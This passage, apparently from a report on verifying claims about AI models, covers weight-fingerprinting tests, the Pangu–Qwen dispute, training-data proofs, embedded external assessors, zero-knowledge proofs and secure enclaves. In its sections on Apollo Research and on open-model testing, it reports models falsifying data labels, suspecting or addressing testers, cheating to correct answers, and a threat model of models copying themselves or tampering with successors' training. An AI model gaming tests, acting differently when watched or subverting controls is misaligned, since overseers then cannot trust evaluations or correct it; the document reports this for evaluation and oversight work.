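A copier could defeat the basic test by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that matches the units twice, using two parts of each layer that a copier would have to shuffle in the same way, and checks whether the matches agree. This version also works when the architectures differ, and it identified the layers that Meta had reused from Llama 3.1 8B in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Its p-values are no longer mathematically guaranteed to be valid, but they appeared valid in tests on 141 unrelated pairs of models.

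Neither version detects distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's replies. The new model starts from its own random weights, so the test classifies it as independent. A positive result also doesn't show which model came first, or whether both were derived from a third model.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many parallel sections called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Days later an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei, in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), of making Pangu from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by "upcycling", which means copying parts of an ordinary model into several experts and then training the result further.

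HonestAGI had compared how the weights were distributed in each model. zhangxinyue (2025) reported in TMTPost that the correlation for the attention layers was 0.927, and that Huawei's published code contained a 2024 copyright notice from the Qwen team. The feed-forward layers, which do most of the rest of the calculation, also had very similar distributions. As a control, HonestAGI showed that two of Alibaba's models differed much more. It concluded that even the 13 trillion tokens of training Huawei had reported would not have erased the inherited pattern.

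Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this on 5 July. *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (The Star, 2025) quotes the lab's statement that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips. It acknowledged that the code for some basic components drew on open-source work, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, The Decoder reported, though an archived copy survives.

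The copyright notice is weak evidence that Huawei copied the weights. It shows only that Huawei reused code, which Huawei admits and open-source licences generally allow. The correlation is more interesting but hard to interpret, because two models could have similar distributions if their developers trained them in similar ways. One contrasting pair doesn't show how often that happens. A test that matches individual units would be much harder to pass by accident.

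The second test from Zhu and colleagues suits this case because it allows for different architectures and both sets of weights are public. If Huawei had copied Qwen's feed-forward layers into its experts, many units should still match. A strong match would be very difficult for Huawei to explain, but finding none would help Huawei less, because training on 13 trillion tokens, about 17 times the further training in the case described above, could have erased it. Newer methods such as *AttnDiff* (2026) could add evidence. *AttnDiff* compares how a model's attention shifts when changing one word makes a prompt contradict itself. In its tests, models derived from Llama 2 7B shared a pattern that Qwen2.5-7B lacked.

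Neither HonestAGI's published evidence nor Huawei's denial settles whether the accusation is true. HonestAGI could make its comparison only because Huawei had released Pangu openly.

### The case for publishing the data

James Landay, a director of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), argues that the public debate should go beyond weights. In HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he says that open weights let people run a model, but that trusting it and improving on it require open source. HAI's standard calls for the code, the tools and the training data, or at least an account of the data that others can audit. Ai2 makes the same case and also asks for checkpoints. Both have an interest in the matter, since Ai2 builds fully open models and Landay wants universities to build them.

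They are plainly right about claims concerning training data. The completion test could raise strong suspicions about Qwen2.5, but researchers could look up the ZebraLogic questions in Olmo's training data. The cleanest evaluations of membership tests also needed fully open models, because nobody can score such a test without knowing which texts the model was trained on. But Landay's word "trust" covers more than training data. A customer who wants to know how often a model makes mistakes in French contracts can test it on some, and a list of its training data would add little.

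To show what its releases make possible, Ai2 cites the work on paraphrased questions, along with research at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins universities on bias in medical uses and on whether models' stated knowledge cutoffs match the information they rely on. It also cites a study of drug names, which appears to be *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invented drugs such as "dimicillin" and found that models often described them as if they were real, because "-cillin" is a common ending for antibiotics. They also measured how far models relied on the ending alone for real drugs. In a multiple-choice test of 653 drug names, Olmo 3 relied mainly on the ending for 120 and on the whole name for 115, and it showed no reliable sign of knowing most of the rest. Because Olmo's training data is public, the researchers could relate these patterns to how much the model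 had seen of each drug in training.

The drug study needed Olmo only for the link to the training data. It ran its first experiments on ten models, including closed ones from Google and OpenAI, so Ai2 overstates this study's need for a fully open model when it says one was essential in every case.

Researchers can also use checkpoints to find out when in training a behaviour appeared. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence. It was 0.46 before training, 0.55 after 10,000 steps and 0.59 after 66,200. Most of the increase therefore came in the first 10,000 steps, which researchers could not have learned from the final weights alone.

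### Copyright, privacy and cost

Most training data comes from the web, and most text on the web is copyrighted. A developer may have a legal defence for training on copyrighted text, but publishing that text for download is a separate act of copying and harder to defend. In 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group got Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used, taken off the site that hosted it. The takedown gives developers an obvious reason to keep quiet about their sources, whether or not they have something to hide.

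Privacy is a better objection to publishing training data than copyright, because it would remain even if every author gave permission. Web pages contain addresses, medical histories and things people have since deleted, and nobody can recall a dataset after others have copied it. But keeping the dataset secret doesn't remove the material from the model. Researchers at Stanford were able to search LAION-5B, an index of billions of pictures, because it was public. In December 2023 they found that it contained links to images of child sexual abuse, and its publisher withdrew it.

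These checks require the developer to reveal its training recipe to competitors, and they take a great deal of computing power. Spiesberger and colleagues took two days on eight high-end chips to process their 260 gigabytes, which included only 1 per cent of the pre-training data. Banaei and colleagues reran 50 billion tokens of a training run of about 4 trillion, for a model with only a billion parameters.

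Fully open models also tend to be less capable than the best open-weight ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Ai2's 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 54.7 on a group of mathematics tests and 30.7 on programming tests. Qwen3 8B scored 67.2 and 46.1, though Llama 3.1 8B scored only 36.9 and 21.2. The mathematics group includes MATH, the source of the MATH-500 questions that Qwen models seem to have memorised, so some of Qwen's lead there may come from memorisation. That would not explain its lead in programming. More fundamentally, findings about Olmo may not hold for the larger closed models that most people use.

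A developer could meet some of these objections without publishing its training data, by letting outsiders search it and see only counts or short extracts. The outsiders would then have to trust that the data they searched was the data used to train the model.

### Proof of training data

Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way to remove that need for trust in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They use the term proof of training data for any procedure by which a developer can convince a checker that particular data produced a particular set of weights. The checker could be a regulator sworn to secrecy, so the data need not become public. Roughly, it would work like this:

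1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and records cryptographic fingerprints of the data, the code and the checkpoints, so that it can't change them later without being caught.
2. It fixes the random starting weights in a way the checker can verify, which makes it harder to work backwards from a finished model to a false history.
3. Afterwards, the checker picks some stretches of training, reruns them from one checkpoint to the next and compares the results.
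4. The checker also tests whether each checkpoint gives unusually high probabilities to the data that supposedly came just before it.

The last step relies on a model retaining recent training data best. Banaei and colleagues found that documents they inserted early in the stage had lost at least 79 per cent of their peak effect by the end. A checker with the right intermediate checkpoint could therefore detect data that has left hardly any trace in the final weights.

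Because of rounding, even an honest rerun of the training won't reproduce the weights exactly. The checker has to allow some difference, and a dishonest developer can try to hide small changes within it. Missing data is also harder to detect than false data, since omitting a few hundred benchmark questions would barely affect a run of trillions of tokens.

A zero-knowledge proof is a stricter, cryptographic alternative that would show that the developer had carried out the training correctly without revealing any of the data, but producing one is slow. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported a system that took 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving the 23,852 steps in the stage of OLMo 2 1B that Banaei and colleagues reran would take more than eight months, and OLMo 2 1B is about a hundred times larger than the image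 model.

As of 2026, these are still research methods, and neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires them. The nearest practical equivalent is a release like OLMo 2, where Banaei and colleagues could reconstruct the order of the data and repeat part of the official training. Even a complete proof would show only which files went into a model, so someone would still have to search those files for the test questions, including the reworded ones that Ai2's filters missed.

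## Outside testing when the weights stay private

A company can let outsiders run tests that need a model's weights without publishing those weights. What the public learns then depends on whom the company or a government lets in and what those people may see and publish. Outsiders test closed models under four main arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who gets in | What they may see | Who controls publication | What they can verify |
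|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research through a hosted service | Any customer, within the terms of use | Replies, and sometimes a few probabilities | The researcher | Performance and behaviour of the product on sale |
| Government testing | Officials and their experts | Sometimes unreleased models, or versions without safeguards | The government, often by agreement with the developer | Dangerous abilities and the strength of safeguards |
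| Embedded assessors | A few people the developer has approved | Some internal models, records and staff | The assessor, after the developer's redactions | Some claims about process and unreleased models |
| Technical proof | Anyone who receives the proof | The result, but not the weights | Whoever holds the proof | That a particular model produced the result |

### Researchers as customers

Anyone with an account can test a closed model through its hosted service and publish the results without asking the company. Some companies also give approved researchers free use. OpenAI's programme has offered up to $1,000 of credit, which lowers the cost of testing but gives researchers no additional access to the model's internals.

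The terms of use are a bigger obstacle. They typically forbid customers from bypassing a model's safeguards or reverse-engineering it, and safety testing often involves trying to do so. A company that notices can close the tester's account and might sue. In January 2024, the artist Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus reported that Midjourney, which runs an image generator, had banned Southen after he showed that the generator would produce near-copies of film stills.

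Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. A technical safe harbour would protect these testers' accounts from suspension. Because a company might protect only friendly researchers, they suggest that universities or other independent bodies could decide who qualifies. Brundage and colleagues also recommend safe harbours, but only for testers who follow established good practice.

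These researchers get little help from American law. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research on AI trustworthiness from the ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

A safe harbour would make black-box testing less risky for the tester without revealing anything more about the model.

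### Government institutes

Governments can ask developers for more access than customers get. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, and the United States soon created a counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US body access to major new models before and after release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the versions it was about to launch.

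OpenAI described a deeper collaboration in September 2025, in which it had given the British institute versions of its models that did not refuse requests, let the testers switch off some safeguards, and shown them the reasoning of its safety monitors. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the protections against biological misuse. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Testers could not have found these faults in a downloaded model, because they were in the filters and software around it.

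Institutes also test how models behave. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated jobs as research assistants in an AI company. They looked for attempts to sabotage safety research and tested whether the models could tell a simulation from real use. A model that can tell them apart might behave well only in the simulation.

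These institutes have mostly relied on developers' cooperation. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information, and that such assessments are usually done under contracts whose terms the public never sees.

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the resulting system is compulsory in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Even a thorough test does little to help the public verify a claim if nobody outside government knows what the testers did or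 found.

The EU has the clearest legal power to insist on a test. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, ask for the source code and appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks the same fine as one that supplies misleading information.

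The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026. The power could be useful even if the Commission rarely tests anything. Cen and Alur argue, using fuel economy stickers as their example, that a company is more careful with its own figures when an official might check them. But the Commission must protect trade secrets, so the public may see only part of what an evaluation finds.

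### Why the final checkpoint is not enough

Private organisations have usually tested closed models shortly before release, often in a hurry. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. It had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could see the model's written reasoning on only two of those days. According to Apollo's *Scheming research* page, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

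In 41 to 51 per cent of samples, Astra also wrote something that showed it suspected a test, which casts doubt on what looks like an enormous improvement. Apollo Research concluded that, given this awareness and the short time, the low rates weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. In February 2026 Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In October it reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon sometimes addressed the testers, writing "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought".

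More time would not solve everything. In Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the organisation gives three reasons why testing the final checkpoint is insufficient:

1. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might start running copies of itself without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor.
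2. Many risks depend on the company as much as on the model. It matters whether monitoring covers every internal use, and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.
3. Models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them.

Its main example is an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, which became public in the summer of 2026. Apollo Research argues that the problem arose much earlier in development, so no test of a final checkpoint could have caught it.

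The first two reasons apply equally to published weights. People normally download a final checkpoint, and by then the company has finished training the model and may have been using it for months. The weights contain no record of what the model did on the company's computers or whether anyone was watching. Intermediate checkpoints from a fully open model would help outsiders trace how a behaviour developed, but only afterwards, and they would not include records of internal use either.

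Weights are more useful against the third problem. Someone with a private copy can spend months studying the model and can examine its internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. Apollo Research argues in *All Governances Papers* that outside evaluators need white-box access for this reason. A developer can grant that access without releasing the weights publicly.

METR, an American non-profit that assesses AI risk, took a broader approach in early 2026, examining each participating company as a whole, regardless of what it was releasing. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company shared its most capable internal models, with their unedited reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

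### OpenAI's pilot

Embedded assessors go further by working inside the company for weeks or months. On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

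OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. Four organisations are taking part:

- Apollo Research planned to place six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They want to know whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice.
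- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Within that run it sets its own priorities. A second assessment, of the monitors themselves, is planned.
- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists what its staff can use: a handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected tests, a large number of transcripts and the company's written safety arguments.
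- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI improve its models. A company can benefit greatly from such help without giving the public any way to check its claims.

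Transluce has published its terms with OpenAI. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve the staff. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the text first and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information.

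Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is awkward because studying unreleased models is one of the main reasons for having embedded assessors. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will read those findings, but customers and researchers won't.

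Under Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI staff mention something in conversation, such as a monitor being switched off for a week, Apollo Research can publish it only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

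### Is this employee-like access?

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several safety researchers said the program isn't enough. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said the outside assessors' access is very narrow. She also said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone who is not on an approved list. Her third complaint was that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, where they might see what staff say to one another about a problem.

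Von Arx's point about interviews is strong. Assessors who choose documents from a list will miss whatever they didn't know to ask for, and staff can tell them what they missed. Staff are less likely to volunteer bad news if their employer has to join the conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. The lack of standards is a reasonable excuse for starting small, but the pilot falls short of a standard Altman had already named in September. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

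The disagreement had grown by early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo Research might be unable to reach a definite result. If so, its right to describe the limits in public will matter a great deal, since readers might otherwise assume there was nothing to find because Apollo found nothing.

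### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic gives outsiders more access. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six people got company hardware, workspace and nearly the same use of internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Japanese report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

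These terms are better than the ones METR had before. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have blocked their review entirely. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

The first report under closer access came out on 5 November. It covered how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, a process claim that no outsider could test by running a model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although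 Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that, on clearly specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

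Readers can examine some of this reasoning, but much of it is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by stating that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its broadest conclusions freely, say where they depended on redacted material, and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

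An assessor who sees more has more to redact. The earlier review was published in full, but its writers had seen only one report. The November team saw far more and had to leave out most of the evidence that had persuaded them. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, is some evidence that this judgement is independent. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but differed from the company in thinking that those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

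The arrangements compare as follows:

| | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks | Eleven weeks for the first report |
| Subject | Whether models subvert controls | Quality of internal alignment tests | How far AI speeds up research |
| Conversations with staff | Approved employees, others on request | No interviews among the published terms | About 15 interviews |
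| What the company may redact | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Any non-public information |
| Assessor may say how redactions affect its conclusions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three assessors still depend on the company to invite them back. Anthropic writes that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it for money or operations. METR meets the financial conditions more easily than the operational one, since it can't do this kind of work without Anthropic's data and equipment.

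### Proving a result without showing the weights

Cryptography offers a way to check one narrow kind of claim without trusting an assessor or the company. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model got a particular score on a test while keeping its weights secret. The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, which is a short string computed from the weights and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the developer has no practical way to find different weights that match it.
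2. The auditor sends the test questions, a marking program and the random numbers that will govern how the model picks its tokens. The commitment came first, so the developer can't train the model on these questions or try many random numbers and keep the best result.
3. The developer runs the model on all the questions, and the marking program produces a score.
4. The developer's software turns the entire calculation into a set of equations. It then produces a proof that the developer knows weights that match the commitment and satisfy every equation.
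5. The auditor runs a short program that accepts or rejects the proof.

The surprising part is that the auditor can check a huge calculation without repeating it. A simple example is a method that the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose that someone claims that A × B = C, where each grid has n rows and n columns. The checker picks a random column of numbers, r, and tests whether:

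A(Br) = Cr

If the claim is true, the two sides always match. If even one number in C is wrong, they match with probability at most 1/p, where p is the number of values from which the checker draws each entry of r. With p at about 2<sup>61</sup>, a false claim would pass less than once in 10<sup>18</sup> attempts. Multiplying grids with 4,096 rows the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million.

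In this example the checker sees all three grids. Zero-knowledge systems use related random checks on hidden numbers, so the auditor sees only commitments and a proof. These systems generally work with exact whole numbers, while models normally run on floating-point numbers, which are rounded. The proof may therefore have to cover a slightly different version of the model from the one the developer usually runs.

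### What a proof costs

Until recently these proofs were far too slow for large models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each reply came from it. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that FlashProve proved replies from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, at 110 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 chip. Maverick appears to be the largest model used for such a proof, but it uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, which makes the proof easier than the total suggests.

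*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. With that overhead, no company would prove every reply to every customer, but proving a benchmark run takes far less computation. If a test had 500 questions and the model wrote 2,000 tokens for each, one chip could prove all one million tokens in about two and a half hours at the reported speed. A reasoning model that wrote ten times as much would take about a day. This is almost nothing compared with what developers spend on training, so cost is no longer a good reason to refuse to prove a published score.

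Proving how a model was run is much easier than proving how it was trained, and zero-knowledge proofs of training are still impractical for large models.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave does a similar job faster by relying on hardware. It is a protected part of a computer whose contents the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read. A test could work like this:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that will run the test and release only the score.
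2. The chip loads the program into the enclave, takes a cryptographic fingerprint of it, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. Both sides check the signature and confirm that the fingerprint belongs to the program they agreed on.
4. The developer sends the weights and the auditor sends the questions, each encrypted so that only the program in the enclave can read them.
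5. The program checks that the weights match the developer's commitment, runs the test and issues a signed score.

This protection hides the auditor's questions from the developer and the model's weights from the auditor. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found in a 2024 benchmark of H100 chips that it slowed most typical requests by less than 7 per cent.

The weakness of testing inside a secure enclave is that everyone has to trust the chip. In October 2025, academic researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from server processors, including attestation keys. The attack requires physical access to the machine. That may be reassuring when the enclave belongs to a cloud company, but a developer that runs the test in its own data centre has that access. The auditor or a neutral third party should therefore hold the hardware.

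The method is also at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues describe trials by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute using software from the non-profit OpenMined, but as of January 2026 these had covered only small systems not in commercial use. Cai and colleagues recommend enclaves as a way for customers to confirm which model a hosted service is running, but note that providers would first have to adopt the necessary hardware.

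### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof covers only the model the developer committed to, which may not be the one customers use. A developer could prove an excellent score for one set of weights and then sell access to a cheaper model. A similar problem arose with open weights in the Maverick affair, when Meta reported the score of a model it had not released.

FlashProve could close this gap, because it can attach a proof to an ordinary reply. The overhead makes proving every reply impractical, but spot checks might be enough. A provider could sign every reply when it sends it, and an auditor could later pick 300 at random and demand proofs for them. If another model had written one reply in 100, the auditor would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. The provider would have to keep the records needed to produce the proofs, and it must not know in advance which replies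 the auditor will choose. Unlike the statistical audits of hosted services, this would detect even a substitute that writes almost exactly like the real model.

Spot checks would help confirm that the closed model in use is the one that was tested, roughly as a checksum does for an open model. The model could still have learned the test answers in training. Customers' requests could also pass through filters and instructions that were absent from the test, unless the proof covered those too. A proof about one model would not cover other models the company uses internally.

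Proofs also work only for checks that someone has written as a program. For example, a proof can show that a model answered 450 of 500 questions correctly, but not that a safety team took a warning seriously.

### Levels of assurance

Since these methods differ so much, readers need to know how much confidence an assessment deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. Their costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the upper levels assumed that serious investment would begin soon after January 2026:

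| Level | Length | Typical access | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with its reasoning and token probabilities, and a little internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Some view of the model's internals, internal records, and interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
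| 3. High | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At level 1, the auditor largely accepts what the company says and can miss deliberate concealment. At level 2, the auditor repeats some internal tests and compares written policies with actual practice, which can expose carelessness or selective reporting but probably not a hidden training run. Level 3 should catch most concealment. Level 4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can, such as rival governments checking an agreement on AI.

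METR's work at Anthropic has several features of level 2, including its length, the interviews and the internal records. The pilots at OpenAI are narrower. None of them comes close to level 3, because each company still decides what the assessors may examine or publish.

White-box access to every model appears only at level 3 of the scale. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model immediately gets this access to that model for free, but lacks the internal information required even at level 1. The scale therefore can't be used to rank a public release against a private audit.

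Brundage and colleagues also warn about what they call portfolio blindness. A company has many models at any time, including early versions, versions customized for particular customers and internal tools. An auditor may correctly conclude that the best-known product is well controlled and still miss a riskier model elsewhere in the company. Testing published weights is even more limited in this way, since the public receives only the models the company chose to release.

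### Who can repeat the work

Embedded assessors can check claims about training runs, internal incidents and models that the public will never use, but very few people can check the assessors' work. Because anyone could run Reflection 70B's weights, outsiders discovered within a day that its scores were wrong. If METR has misread the evidence at Anthropic, only METR's and Anthropic's staff are well placed to notice.

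In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that this is a serious problem while the science is so young, and that words such as "auditing" and "verifying" are premature. An accountant can audit a company in private because accountants have agreed on what its books should contain. But nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies seldom make safety claims precise enough to verify. Cotra wants the evidence made public so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards.

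Anthropic replies, in effect, that some of this evidence can't be public because it would help malicious users or reveal commercial secrets about compute and training. The first concern is hard to dismiss, because a list of ways around the protections against biological misuse should not be published. The second is weaker when the redacted material is the main support for a conclusion that affects everyone, though publishing that material could speed up the race that worries Cotra.

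A second team with the same access could reduce the dependence on one group's judgement without the company having to publish anything. Brundage and colleagues require several independently chosen teams at level 4. If teams reached different conclusions from the same records, readers would know that the evidence was ambiguous. Most of these assessments currently use one team, which the company chooses.

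## Who tests open models, and whether the results apply in use

Outsiders can test an open-weight model without a company's permission. The fourth premise of the case for open weights is that they actually do, and that their results hold for the model people use. It is broadly true that outsiders test the best-known models. It is much less certain that the results hold in use, because people often use a compressed, retrained or filtered version of the file the testers downloaded.

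### How soon the tests come

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has published a series of evaluations of Chinese open-weight models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first, which appeared about eight months after DeepSeek released R1. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent body.) Later evaluations came much sooner:

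| Model | Developer | Model released | CAISI's results | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 14 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 34 days |

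The wait for R1 makes testing look a little slower than it was, because the White House asked for these evaluations only in July 2025. The week for Kimi K3 makes it look faster, because CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested that model before Moonshot AI had published the weights. That evaluation was the quickest but also the narrowest. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way the model was hosted limited the testers to a few cybersecurity tests.

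Companies often test open models sooner than governments do. Nine days after GLM-5.2 was released, the Axios article *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had tested the model and found it level with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities.

Its successor, GLM-5.3, drew more attention. Z.ai warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment in September, and Anthropic, a competitor, published its own twelve days later. On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute released an assessment that found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at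 developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The testing company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks but also broke its instructions, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

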